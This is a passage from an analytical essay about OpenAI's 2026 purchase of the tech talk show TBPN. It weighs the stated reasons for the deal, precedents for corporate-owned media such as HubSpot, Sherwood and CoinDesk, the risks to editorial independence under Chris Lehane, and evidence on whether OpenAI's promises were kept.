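TBPN probably has few viewers among the voters who told NBC News that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, so Altman's motive explains the hosts' marketing work better than it explains the purchase of the show.

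## Does building AGI make ordinary corporate communications unsuitable?

A large company's communications department writes press releases, briefs reporters before a launch, arranges interviews with executives and responds when something goes wrong. Its marketing department buys advertising and runs the company's website, newsletters and social media accounts. OpenAI was already doing these things before April 2026. When customers revolted over the military contract, Altman conceded that the deal looked sloppy and promised to change it, which is ordinary crisis response.

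OpenAI also had places to explain AI at length. Its global affairs team published a newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025), with about 30 issues by early 2026 on subjects such as jobs, energy use and pop culture's influence on opinions of AI. The summary of the first issue begins "AI isn't well understood", which is close to Simo's starting point. The company held public talks through its OpenAI Forum, including one in February 2026 on child sexual abuse that featured the chief executive of Thorn, a child-protection charity.

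Simo may not have counted channels that a company owns as part of the "standard communications playbook", but people in marketing usually do. Hunt (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing into* that for decades companies have drawn attention to their products with a mix of paid, owned and earned media. If he is right, a company that buys a talk show is spending more than usual on owned media, which is a standard part of the playbook.

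### The case for Simo

A sympathetic reader can make a stronger case for Simo's claim than she did. Companies usually write their communications for possible customers, and someone who doesn't want a new phone can ignore the phone maker. But OpenAI says it is trying to build AGI, and if it succeeds, an accountant who has never used ChatGPT may lose her job or see it change. OpenAI therefore owes an explanation to people who will never buy anything from it. It also knows things they need to know, such as what its next models can do and which dangers worry its researchers.

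AGI takes time to explain. A press release announces one event, and a reporter may use two sentences from a half-hour interview. Neither helps much with a question like whether a model that passes a law exam can do a lawyer's job, because the answer depends on details and changes every few months. On a live show that runs for three hours a day, an engineer can spend twenty minutes on the question and come back later to correct what she said.

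Lehane makes a similar case in Semafor's *Is X downranking TBPN clips?* (2026), saying OpenAI bought the show to help explain how AI works and why it matters, at a time when many people are worried about its effects on society and the economy. He told Gold and Stelter that TBPN was less about breaking news than about "breaking down the ideas that are behind AI". Such explanation is needed, as only 5% of American adults trust AI "a lot", according to a YouGov finding cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s TBPN talk show deal adds media muscle to encourage AI discourse*.

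This is a good argument for a duty to explain. It also supports a duty to listen, since OpenAI can't know what its technology means for a nurse or a teacher unless it hears from them. Both duties go beyond publicizing products, so to that extent Simo is right that a company like OpenAI needs more than press releases.

But neither duty requires OpenAI to own the place where the conversation happens. A drug company owes patients a full account of its product's risks, but that doesn't mean it should buy a medical journal. If AGI matters as much as Simo believes, that is a reason for OpenAI not to buy TBPN, because the more a technology changes people's lives, the more they need to hear about it from people who don't work for its maker.

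She could reply that independent outlets no longer have the money to do the job. In Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company*, Sally McMillan, a former journalist and professor, writes that about one in three newsroom jobs disappeared from 2008 to 2020. But OpenAI can also help newsrooms by giving them money, and it already does. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) reports that the company has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google has given, and that separate gifts bring the total considerably higher. Tofel, who once ran the business side of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, urges caution about the money. Grants can buy influence too, but a newsroom that takes one still has other supporters and can turn down the next.

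TBPN was profitable and growing fast, so it did not need rescuing. Even if OpenAI paid only $100 million, the bottom of the reported range, it spent four times as much on this one talk show as on those grants, which totaled $25 million.

### Other companies with their own media

Simo presents the purchase as a response to an unusual situation, though she doesn't claim it is unprecedented. Companies in ordinary situations have done similar things for a century. Gold and Stelter begin with RCA, which created NBC in 1926, and NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public, adds examples from General Electric, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Axios lists more recent ones, including Robinhood, a share-trading app, and Plaid, which connects banks to financial apps.

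| Owner or sponsor | Outlet | Year | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | NBC | 1926 | Partly to sell radios | Became a major network; now belongs to Comcast |
| General Electric | General Electric Theater | 1953 (television) | Goodwill towards the company | Ended in 1962 |
| Microsoft, with NBC | MSNBC | 1996 | News on cable and online | Microsoft left in stages, finally in 2012; the channel carried on |
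| Andreessen Horowitz | Future | 2021 | To publish its own view of technology | Short-lived |
| HubSpot | The Hustle | 2021 | To find customers for its software | Still publishing in 2026 |
| Robinhood | Sherwood | 2023 | Financial news for a wide audience | Staff cuts and the end of its website in 2026; newsletters continue |
| Plaid | This Week in Fintech | 2026 | Reputation and customer relationships | Too recent to judge |

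Journalists and executives picked most of these cases because they are well known, so we can't infer from them how such ventures usually turn out. The cases do show that the idea is old and that companies have had many reasons for it, none involving AGI.

RCA is the most flattering comparison for OpenAI because it was also introducing a new technology to the public. But RCA had to make sure somebody produced programmes, since a radio was useless without them, while people can use ChatGPT without a talk show.

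Ronald Reagan's role at General Electric comes closest to what Simo planned for the hosts, although the company only sponsored its drama series. Reagan presented the programme on television, toured the company's factories and gave speeches on its behalf. Simo similarly wanted to use the TBPN team's talent "outside of the show".

HubSpot, which sells marketing software, has done this more often than anyone else in the table. It bought The Hustle, a business newsletter, in February 2021 for a reported $27 million, a figure that some shareholders disputed, according to Marketing Brew's *A Conversation with HubSpot CMO Kipp Bodnar as HubSpot Acquires The Hustle* (2021). Bodnar, HubSpot's marketing chief, predicted that marketers would "think more like media companies". The Hustle was still sending a daily news roundup under HubSpot's name in 2026. HubSpot also bought Starter Story, an outlet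 for entrepreneurs, in February 2026. MarTech's *HubSpot supercharges its media engine by buying Starter Story* puts the outlet's YouTube subscribers at more than 800,000, over ten times as many as TBPN had, and describes HubSpot's media business as a way to create demand for its products.

Sherwood is a less encouraging example. In January 2023, Robinhood announced it as a subsidiary for news about markets, business and "the culture of money", and hired Joshua Topolsky, the founder of The Verge, to edit it (Robinhood, 2023). Status, a media industry newsletter, describes Sherwood as a standalone editorial operation, so Sherwood's journalists had the kind of separation that OpenAI promised TBPN.

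Sherwood News lasted in that form for less than three and a half years. Roush (2026), in *Sherwood News is ending its website*, quotes a June Wall Street Journal report that Robinhood would close the site and distribute Sherwood's reporting through newsletters and its own app. Sherwood's masthead listed 28 people, 16 of them editorial staff, before that month's layoffs, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood cuts Sherwood News staff in app content push*. In July, Status wrote that Robinhood had "gutted the newsroom". A Robinhood spokesperson said the company was concentrating on the channels with the most impact and "meeting customers where they are".

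Robinhood did this by deciding, as an owner can, that it wanted a different kind of media business. It did not have to interfere with a single article. Sherwood also had some income of its own from advertising, which TBPN was about to give up.

### Going direct

By 2026 many people in the technology industry used the term "going direct" for publishing a company's message on its own channels, or on friendly ones, to reach its audience without going through journalists. Fortune (2026) noted the day after Simo's message that prominent investors and start-ups had been promoting the idea for a few years, and that Altman seemed to be following them. Its technology editor, Alexei Oreskovic, thought the purchase might be less of a distraction than it looked, because owning a media outlet is the fastest way for a company to repair its image before selling shares.

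Founders speak directly to the public mainly because they think reporters cut and frame what they say unfairly, and because they think people who build technology can explain it better than people who write about it. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* says that entrepreneurs and venture capital firms built their own media partly out of frustration with coverage of Silicon Valley. A harsher post on the sports and culture site Defector, *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI*, describes an "intense hostility" to the press among AI companies and traces it to older figures such as Peter Thiel, the investor who secretly funded lawsuits against a media company until it collapsed.

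The second reason has some merit, since an engineer may well explain a model better than a general reporter would. But a reporter also checks what the engineer says, asks about things the company would rather not discuss, and calls people who disagree. When a company bypasses reporters, it and its audience lose those checks along with the bad framing.

OpenAI had been communicating directly with the public long before it bought TBPN. Altman announced the military contract on X, but still had to explain it again within days.

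Simo was leaving the playbook of a traditional press office for an approach that was also common enough by then to count as standard, since technology companies had been going direct for years. The host of the business podcast Metacast, in the episode *Inside HubSpot's go-direct media playbook*, describes HubSpot as an early mover, well ahead of Andreessen Horowitz, which had recently bought the podcast network Turpentine. NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, said that technology companies were running "a familiar playbook" by buying or creating media, and mentioned that even Trader Joe's, a grocery chain, has a podcast.

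### Lehane's appeals to history

Lehane told Gold and Stelter that the purchase belonged to a long history of "companies and entities owning and acquiring media properties", and gave Westinghouse's ownership of CBS and Microsoft's part in MSNBC as examples. He also compared the deal to sponsored content in news outlets and to the channels that sports teams run.

The first two examples have little to do with explaining a new technology. Westinghouse, an old electrical manufacturer, wanted to be a broadcaster. It bought CBS in 1995, then sold off its industrial businesses and took the CBS name. Microsoft went into MSNBC as a partner of NBC, an established news organisation that kept the channel when Microsoft left.

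Sponsored content and channels run by sports teams are better comparisons, though less helpful to OpenAI. Readers know to discount an article labeled as paid for by a company, and fans don't expect a football club's channel to investigate the club. If TBPN is like these, OpenAI has bought a legitimate form of marketing, and Simo promises too much when she describes a space for "real, constructive conversation."

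According to The Slop News, a self-described AI newsroom and a weak source for this, OpenAI's newsletter *The Prompt* also made the historical case by comparing TBPN's position to that of ABC and NBC inside large conglomerates, and it mentioned Microsoft and MSNBC too. The networks show that a news operation can survive inside a bigger company. But their parent companies' businesses, such as theme parks and cable subscriptions, are a small part of what ABC and NBC cover, while OpenAI and its competitors are among TBPN's main subjects.

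Simo told staff that standard communications practice didn't suit OpenAI, while Lehane told reporters that OpenAI was doing what companies have long done. Both can be right if she was comparing OpenAI's approach with that of a modern press office and he was comparing it with corporate practice over the past century. In that case, though, the novelty of AI explains very little, because companies that made radios or traded shares reached the same conclusion as Simo without believing they were about to transform all intellectual work.

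### Malik's comparison with propaganda

Malik also thinks the idea is old, but his precedents are more sinister. He opens his post with a line from Lenin about newspapers, follows it with Simo's playbook remark and comments, "Different century. Same logic". He then cites Edward Bernays, a pioneer of American public relations, whose book *Propaganda* (1928) defended the deliberate shaping of public opinion as an important part of democracy. Malik writes that Bernays's clients American Tobacco and United Fruit hired him to do what OpenAI is doing now, which is to promote a product "by presenting it as a massive societal shift".

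The comparison with Bernays has merit. In 1929 he helped American Tobacco sell cigarettes to women by arranging for a group of women to smoke during New York's Easter parade and promoting the cigarettes as "torches of freedom". If publicists were tying products to social change a century ago, then Simo's "really big technological shift" fits the familiar corporate playbook.

The comparison has limits. Simo's description may be true, since AI is already changing how many people work, whereas cigarettes did not free anyone. Bernays also kept the tobacco company's role in the parade quiet, while OpenAI announced its purchase on its website.

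Malik's passage on Lenin is mostly rhetoric, and its history is shaky. Malik identifies the revolutionary newspaper that Lenin called for in 1902 as *Pravda*, which did not appear until 1912. Lenin was helping to edit a different paper, *Iskra*, at the time. Malik is joking when he says *Pravda* was "technically editorially independent too", since it became the official paper of a ruling party that banned its rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, can't close down The Verge or the Wall Street Journal, and anyone who distrusts TBPN can watch something else. Malik's objection to putting the show under a political strategist is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Lenin.

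Two other technology writers saw less cunning in the purchase. *Om Malik and Ben Thompson on OpenAI Buying TBPN* (2026), a post on John Gruber's blog Daring Fireball, includes the comment that a "confident company" would not need to spend $150 million (the post gives no source for the price) on a YouTube show to keep its coverage positive. It also quotes Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery and saw little evidence of "any sort of overarching plan" at OpenAI. Both were judging from the company's public behaviour. If they are right, OpenAI's problem was that it lacked a clear strategy to communicate, not that it had outgrown ordinary communications.

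### O'Mara's warning and Hunt's defence

Historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be buying TBPN partly because it could. She also placed the deal in a pattern of technology companies and investors starting their own channels, such as Andreessen Horowitz's Future. Such outlets, she said in the report carried by Michigan Public, are "advancing the goals of their owners and sponsors". She called the purchase a double-edged sword, because an audience that sees an outlet as a company's PR vehicle may take its messages less seriously.

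Readers don't expect a press release to be impartial, so a company loses no credibility when they notice who wrote it. TBPN is worth more to OpenAI than a press release only as long as viewers believe the hosts mean what they say. Simo called editorial independence the foundation of the show's credibility, but she did not mention that the purchase itself could damage that credibility.

Hunt made the fullest defence of the deal, in a Fortune commentary nine days after Simo's message. He has a commercial interest in the idea, because he is the HubSpot vice-president in charge of its media business. He argues that an audience's trust makes a media property valuable, and that when HubSpot bought The Hustle and similar outlets, "that relationship transferred". He writes that audiences don't care "who signs the checks", and that ownership is irrelevant if the business model protects editorial quality,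 the owner invests in growth, and the people in charge know how to run media.

HubSpot's experience somewhat supports this, since The Hustle has survived for more than five years under its ownership. But Hunt offers no figures on whether readers trust it as much as they did before the purchase, and he would be unlikely to publish them if they were bad. The Hustle is also an easier case than TBPN, whose hosts talk about AI every day. The Hustle covers business in general, of which HubSpot is a small part, so its writers seldom have to choose between their readers and their employer.

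Hunt is more doubtful about TBPN's prospects than his general argument would suggest. He says its audience is small and that OpenAI has yet to show how it will turn attention into business. HubSpot does this by turning readers into sales leads. He also warns that branded content and advertising, the usual ways to make money from an audience of that size, would make editorial independence hard to sustain. OpenAI was ending the show's advertising, which removed one source of pressure but left OpenAI as the hosts' only source of money.

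Sherwood is a counterexample to his claim that ownership is irrelevant. It had an experienced editor, a separate newsroom and a rich owner, and readers may never have cared that Robinhood was paying. But the expense mattered to Robinhood, which stopped paying for most of Sherwood in June 2026.

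## Can TBPN be independent while it works on OpenAI's marketing?

In the note, Simo promised TBPN control over its programming, guests and editorial decisions. OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that TBPN's makers would set their own production schedule, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products, Buys Tech-Industry Talk* (2026). Gold and Stelter report that Dylan Abruscato, TBPN's president, said in a post on X that TBPN would control its branding too.

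At least some of this is in a contract, since Lehane told Semafor that the commitment is "built into the agreement". Tubefilter reports that these terms, TBPN's Editorial Independence Covenant, will limit OpenAI's ability to influence coverage.

Almost nothing else about the covenant is public. Neither company appears to have published the text, and news reports don't say how long it lasts, who can enforce it or what OpenAI would owe for breaking it. If it expired with the hosts' employment contracts, it would protect two people for a few years and then leave the programme unprotected. TBPN can hardly sue its owner, so the right to enforce the covenant would have to belong to someone else, most likely Coogan and Hays as the sellers, and they would be suing their own employer.

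Even if they won, they might struggle to show that a dropped guest had cost them any money. A fixed penalty, or a clause giving them back the show's name, would deter OpenAI far more than an ordinary claim for damages. The covenant may contain a term like this, but nobody has said so. Neither company has publicly promised anything about the show's budget, the hosts' job security or how much of their time the marketing work may take.

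### One team with two jobs

Abram Brown of The Information says the hosts are taking on a "dual role", presenting the show while becoming "in-house marketing strategists". He suggests, half joking, that they might coach Altman before his next late-night TV appearance.

A newspaper normally has separate staff for selling advertising and writing the news, and it tries to stop the first group from influencing the second. The Next Web uses the usual term for this, an editorial firewall. TBPN had only eleven staff, and its two presenters are among the people whose marketing ideas Simo wanted. Suppose Coogan advises OpenAI on how to launch a coding tool, and the launch then comes up on his show. If he praises the tool, viewers can't tell whether he is giving his opinion or still helping to market it. If he thinks the tool is poor, saying so means criticising a campaign he helped to plan.

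The hosts also have to keep secrets because of their marketing work. People in technology love guessing when the next model will come out, and a host who knows the date can't honestly join in. He can pretend not to know, avoid the subject or leak the answer. OpenAI's plan to sell shares makes this harder, because its lawyers could ask the hosts to avoid certain subjects even if they aren't trying to protect the company's image.

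Simo wrote that she would use the team's talent "outside of the show", so she evidently meant to keep the marketing work separate from the show. To help, the hosts could refuse to advise on products they expect to discuss, or tell viewers whenever they have advised on one. Abruscato and the producers could do most of the marketing. OpenAI and TBPN don't seem to have announced any such rule.

When Brown asked Hays in 2025 whether TBPN would look for investors, Hays said it could probably raise $15 million within an hour, but he believed "it would destroy us". Brown doesn't explain why, and Hays may have feared pressure to grow rather than pressure on what he said. Still, an investor with a small stake would have had much less power over the show than OpenAI has.

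### Reporting to Chris Lehane

Lehane became known in Bill Clinton's White House, where he worked to discredit the president's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile for Transformer, Lapowsky credits him with coining "vast right-wing conspiracy" as a name for the Clintons' opponents. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules, then set up Fairshake, a political fund that the cryptocurrency industry used against unfriendly candidates in the 2024 elections. Lehane was advising Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He joined the company a few months later and took charge of its global policy in August 2024.

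He has been open about his methods. In 2012 he co-wrote *Masters of Disaster*, a book with ten commandments for damage control. The seventh is "Respond with Overwhelming Force". In a talk at Amherst College he said that people who take shots at you should "pay some type of price", at least by having the public learn who they are and what they stand to gain.

Lapowsky spoke to 18 people, including several who admire Lehane. Jim Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, told her that Lehane truly cares about children, and OpenAI said he aims to make AI's disruption benefit people. Some of the harsher claims come from former employees who would not be named. Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded a non-profit that OpenAI subpoenaed. The outline of Lehane's career doesn't depend on any of these people's accounts.

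The profile cites a Wired report that Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, wrote in his farewell message that the team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI defended the team's "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire its chief economist. Cunningham's claim is one departing employee's opinion, and Lapowsky doesn't say that Lehane supervised the team. But he and TBPN's critics share the concern that people can gradually become advocates when their employer cares a great deal about their conclusions.

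Several of those critics objected more to Lehane than to the sale. Malik (2026) sarcastically calls the show's place in OpenAI's organisation "the best part of the announcement", and argues that nobody puts an independent outlet under a political operative. On Daring Fireball, John Gruber pretends to be sure that TBPN will stay as independent as the Washington Post under Jeff Bezos and CBS News under David Ellison. He then mocks the idea that a publication could stay independent while "reporting to the head of PR for a company they ostensibly cover". Lehane's job is global affairs, not PR, but he also speaks to the press for OpenAI, including about this deal.

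Companies have owned media outlets and left them alone, so the purchase alone doesn't show that TBPN will lose its independence. The reporting line is more of a concern, because it makes Lehane the person likely to argue over the hosts' budget and judge their work. Unlike the head of a media division, who would do well when the show did, Lehane does well when politicians and voters see AI as OpenAI would like them to, so judging TBPN partly by that would be part of his job. But the hosts had to report to somebody, and a boss as senior as Lehane can keep other executives away from them if he wants to.

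### How OpenAI could influence the show without giving orders

Before the sale TBPN had more than 25 advertisers, so on average each brought in less than 4% of its advertising income. The hosts could risk annoying almost any of them. Post Alley describes the new arrangement as trading advertising for "a sole sponsorship", and that sponsor, OpenAI, is also one of the companies the hosts discuss most.

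Losing the advertisers relieves the pressure that Hunt described in Fortune (2026), and TBPN no longer has to please Google, a former sponsor. But the hosts have also given up a way to break with OpenAI. With $30 million a year coming in, they could have quarrelled with a new owner and still had a viable business. Once the sponsors have gone, anyone who wanted to run TBPN without OpenAI would have to win them back first.

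The show could also change if some guests refuse to appear. OpenAI promised that the hosts could invite anyone, but it can't make an executive at Google or Anthropic accept. Axios raised the possibility that rivals would stay away, and Semafor thought the sale would probably put off at least some guests and viewers. If so, the programme would become more favourable to OpenAI even if Lehane never intervened.

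A hypothetical example shows where the known promises help. A newspaper reports at 10 a.m. Pacific time, an hour before TBPN goes on air, that OpenAI released a product after its own engineers warned of a serious fault.

| Time | What the hosts do | Who could affect it | Do the known promises cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Read the story | Colleagues who have already told them about the fault in confidence | No |
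| 10:10 | Decide how much time to give it | An executive who wants them to drop it | Yes |
| 10:20 | Ask OpenAI for its side | Press officers they may work with on marketing | No |
| 10:30 | Look for a guest | OpenAI, by offering Altman; outsiders, by refusing to come | Partly |
| 11:00 | Discuss it live | Nobody, until they have said it | Yes |
| Next month | Ask for money or staff | Lehane and other executives | Apparently not |

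If an executive called at 10:10 and told the hosts to ignore the story, they could refuse and cite the contract. They would find it harder to know how to respond to a friendly call asking them to include OpenAI's side. Press officers make such calls to every newsroom, and it would be strange for OpenAI to call CNBC and not its own show. But the person calling TBPN might have been planning an advertisement with Hays the day before.

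Hays might also have heard about the engineers' warnings at that meeting. If so, he couldn't tell viewers the story was true without betraying a confidence, or call it doubtful without misleading them. The easiest course would be to read out the headline, say that OpenAI disputes it and move on. The covenant wouldn't help viewers here, because Hays would have made the editorial decision himself.

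Altman would be the obvious guest, and most programmes would be delighted to get him, but Coogan and Hays would be questioning the head of the company that pays them. The newspaper's reporter might not want to explain her story to two OpenAI employees. And if the hosts did embarrass OpenAI, nobody would have to punish them, because Lehane could be a little less enthusiastic the next time they asked for another producer.

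### What Coogan, Altman and Lehane replied

Coogan said on the day of the announcement that a live show doesn't need to run anything past anyone. Broadcasting live does rule out the simplest kind of control, in which an executive cuts lines from a script. It also makes later tampering easier to catch, because thousands of people have already seen the original. But a host can still decide on his own, while his guest is talking, not to ask an awkward question, and three hours of live television a day give him many chances to do so.

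Axios quotes Altman as writing on X, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us." He added that he would probably help by making the occasional stupid decision. The statement is useful to the hosts because they can quote it to any colleague who complains about their coverage. But it is only an expectation, and "any easier" means easier than before. TBPN was already friendly to OpenAI, so it could meet that expectation without ever asking Altman a hard question.

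Lehane's argument is the most serious of the three because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's good intentions. He told Semafor that the show works best when people see it as independent. If so, OpenAI would damage its own purchase by interfering.

For most news this is probably right. TBPN's viewers would read about the faulty product elsewhere within minutes. Keeping it off the show would gain OpenAI very little, and a leaked order to do so would make the hosts look like puppets, so a sensible executive wouldn't interfere.

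The incentive weakens when more money is at stake. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 0.05% fall in its value would be $426 million, more than it probably paid for TBPN. If the hosts were about to say something new and damaging just before the share offering, OpenAI might sensibly sacrifice their credibility to stop them. This wouldn't happen often, because people who don't do investigations rarely have anything new and damaging to say. If the hosts did, they would probably have learned it at work and have to keep it secret anyway.

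Lehane's incentive also depends on what the audience notices. Viewers would notice if a well-known critic of OpenAI disappeared from the schedule, but not if the hosts left out a follow-up question. An owner who cared only about the show's reputation might even welcome jokes about Altman's stupid decisions, because they make the hosts sound free without harming the company. So by his argument, OpenAI has a good reason to avoid visible interference and tolerate visible criticism, but much less reason to worry if the hosts grow gentler on their own.

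Lehane weakened his case by telling Gold and Stelter that the deal is about messaging. They also quote Mike Isaac, who covers Silicon Valley for the New York Times, calling the purchase "a marketing expense". A marketing expense has to pay off eventually, but a programme can be independent and popular without improving anyone's opinion of OpenAI.

### Does a friendly show need independence?

Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, called TBPN a specialist in "schmoozy interviews" with technology executives. In a passage that Gold and Stelter quoted, he described OpenAI's promise as irrelevant and asked, "Can you imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI?" But he also said there is a place for "techies to talk with other techies".

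The hosts more or less agree with his description. "We were never in the scoop industry," Coogan said on air that Thursday, according to TheWrap, which also saw little risk that TBPN would uncover anything unflattering about OpenAI or its rivals. Defector, more harshly, called the worry about the sale understandable but unwarranted, since TBPN already cheered so devotedly for rich and powerful people in technology that it was "indistinguishable from marketing".

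Peers is right about investigations. TBPN did none before the sale, so OpenAI can't have stopped them. But Coogan and Hays judge every day which launch matters most, whether a rival's model is better than OpenAI's and which start-up has a future. Their viewers include people who choose what software to buy and which companies to fund. A host can love the technology industry and still be fair to the companies in it, but in April 2026 Coogan and Hays went to work for one of those companies, OpenAI.

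So the sale put at risk something more modest than investigative reporting, and Peers's argument doesn't address it. But what he points out does make the promise harder to test. Readers would notice if a newspaper stopped publishing critical stories about its owner, but TBPN could become slightly friendlier than it already was and even a regular viewer might not be sure.

### What happened at CoinDesk

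CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, received a similar promise when Bullish, a crypto exchange, bought it in November 2023 for about $75 million. Bullish (2023) announced that CoinDesk would remain an independent subsidiary under its chief executive, Kevin Worth, and his existing team. Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, would chair an editorial committee to ensure journalistic independence.

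Bullish broke its promise about the managers within three months. In February 2024 it forced out Worth and several others and gave his job to Sara Stratoberdha, its former head of business development, who had never worked in media. Fortune (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying she was committed to CoinDesk's independence. A CoinDesk employee told the magazine that the shake-up was expected because the site was struggling to bring in revenue.

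That November Callan Quinn, a CoinDesk reporter, wrote about the crypto billionaire Justin Sun, who had paid $6.2 million for an artwork made of a banana taped to a wall and then eaten it in front of an audience. Schwartz (2024), in *Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk’s new owners to remove banana article*, reported for Fortune that Sun's team complained about the article's tone. Sun's company, Tron, was a major sponsor of CoinDesk's main conference. Bullish demanded that the editors delete the article, and they did. Journalists asked their bosses to restore it with an editor's note. Murray, who had since become executive editor of the Washington Post but was still the committee's only member, resigned from the committee.

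Later that week Bullish fired the editor-in-chief, Kevin Reynolds, and two deputies, Nick Baker and Marc Hochstein. Schwartz (2024), in *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy*, adds that the deleted article appeared to be accurate and that CoinDesk did not print the usual retraction notice. He also quotes an email in which Stratoberdha told staff that the reasons for the firings were cutting costs and "productivity". Citing The Block, Roush (2024) reports in *Upset CoinDesk staffers send letter to owner* that staff wrote to the owner that the editorial committee had evidently been "all for show".

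The deletion is well established. Schwartz relied on unnamed sources, but Quinn later described the deletion under her own name in CJR's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (2025) and said that Baker had called her to apologise. The reason for the dismissals is still in dispute. They came within weeks of the editors' protest, which looks bad, but Stratoberdha said that Bullish had already planned the layoffs and was not responding to the article or the protest.

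CoinDesk's earlier history is more encouraging for TBPN. CoinDesk's previous owner, Digital Currency Group, was also a crypto company, and CJR credits the site with courageous and sometimes unflattering coverage of that owner. In 2022 CoinDesk broke the story that led to the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. The crash that followed hurt Digital Currency Group so badly that it had to sell the site. An owner from inside the industry can therefore leave journalists alone even when their reporting badly hurts its business, but the same newsroom can lose that freedom when it is sold.

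TBPN is better protected than CoinDesk was against pressure from sponsors, because OpenAI has ended TBPN's advertising. The pressure on CoinDesk came from a sponsor, and Michael Casey, who used to work there, told CJR that relying on a small group of powerful sponsors was "what condemned us". Lehane also says TBPN's protection is in the contract, whereas Bullish's best-known commitments were in a press release.

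In other respects TBPN is worse off than CoinDesk. CoinDesk had a named outsider, Murray, whose job was to defend its independence. He couldn't save the article, but his resignation helped alert the public that something was wrong. OpenAI and TBPN have announced no equivalent. Bullish also did not give CoinDesk's journalists a second job in its marketing department. It did include them in a company email about its plans to sell shares, which they were supposed to keep secret. TBPN's hosts could expect to have to keep such secrets much more often.

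Coogan and Hays have one advantage that Reynolds and his deputies lacked. Bullish could replace its editors and still own a news site, but OpenAI would have trouble running TBPN without the two hosts people watch it for. The possibility that they would leave may protect TBPN's independence more than the covenant does, depending on what they signed. California generally bans clauses that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, but it makes an exception for people who sell their business. If OpenAI used that exception, Coogan and Hays could leave but might have to wait years before starting a similar show.

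## Have the note's promises about TBPN been kept?

TBPN stayed on the air, which was the easiest of Simo's promises to keep. Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026), a November guide for publicists, lists the same two hosts, the same three live hours every weekday and the same reporting line to Lehane. No journalist appears to have reported that OpenAI vetoed a guest, canceled a segment or told the hosts what to cover. This is only mildly reassuring. Unnamed sources told Fortune about the article that CoinDesk deleted, but TBPN had only about ten people who could complain, and all of them work for OpenAI.

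### Guests

Axios had warned that executives at rival companies might stay away from TBPN. There were about 170 weekdays between the sale and the start of December, but programme listings and transcripts name guests for only 13 shows, all between 24 April and 13 August. None of those guests was a current executive of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. The closest was Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and left in 2025. StationLM's *Anthropic*, a page in a podcast index, lists him as a guest on 13 August.

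Before the sale, Microsoft and Anthropic staff often came on the show. TBPN Digest (2025), a daily summary of the show, lists four guests from Microsoft on 28 October 2025 alone: Satya Nadella, the chief executive; Jay Parikh, who runs an AI division; and Kyle Daigle and Jared Palmer of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic* lists five interviews with Anthropic staff in the six months to February 2026. Alex Albert appeared on 5 August and 30 September, Mike Krieger on 29 September, and Sholto Douglas on 24 November and 5 February. Each came to talk about a new Claude model.

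Anthropic released another model, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. The hosts discussed it at length the next day, according to the transcript of *Facebook gets a movie, Anthropic gets a Fable* (2026), but had no guests from Anthropic. Their guests included Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested early in OpenAI, and Bret Taylor, who became chairman of OpenAI's board in 2023.

This is the pattern Axios predicted, though 13 shows are too few to establish it. Nine of them fall within about two weeks in summer, and episode titles often leave people out. The title of the June show, for example, names only three of its six scheduled guests. TBPN Digest also lists no interview with Anthropic's staff in the eight weeks before the sale, so Anthropic may have had other reasons to stay away, such as its quarrel with OpenAI over the military contract. If rivals are refusing invitations, OpenAI hasn't broken its promise,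 but the show has become less useful to viewers who want to hear from the whole industry.

The hosts have invited guests who are not uncritical supporters of OpenAI. John Gruber, who mocked the promise of independence on Daring Fireball in April, was a guest on 3 August, although StationLM's listing doesn't give his topic. The show's newsletter for 19 May, *Google I/O Starts Today*, lists Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' capabilities, including potentially dangerous ones, in the day's line-up. The newsletter also promotes a clip from the day before in which Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, talks about people who are unhappy about AI, a group Simo's note left out. She describes college students' growing resentment of AI because graduates they know can't find jobs.

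### Has OpenAI helped the show grow?

Simo wrote that OpenAI would help TBPN "scale", but did not say whether she meant viewers, staff or programmes. In June the Television Academy still put TBPN's audience at 70,000, and TBPN does not appear to have published a newer figure.

CEOInterviews.AI, which carries the transcript of the 10 June show, lists 4,914 views for it. This is probably the count for one upload on one platform, so it does not show that the audience had collapsed. The number of people who watch a whole episode may also be the wrong measure. *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass*, an Above Avalon essay written the day after the purchase, points out that short clips from the show attract far more attention than the live broadcast. The show could therefore gain a lot of influence without gaining live viewers, but no one seems to have published figures for the clips either.

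Abruscato has talked about expanding into college tours and events. There is no public sign that either had happened by early December. OpenAI may be paying for new staff or equipment, but neither company has said so.

The advertising did not stop at once. The 10 June show, more than two months after the sale, opened with a plug for Ramp. The hosts may have been fulfilling the year-long sponsorships they had already sold.

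There is almost no evidence on whether OpenAI has kept this promise. If it has spent eight months and a lot of money helping TBPN grow, the results are not yet visible from outside.

### Work for OpenAI outside the show

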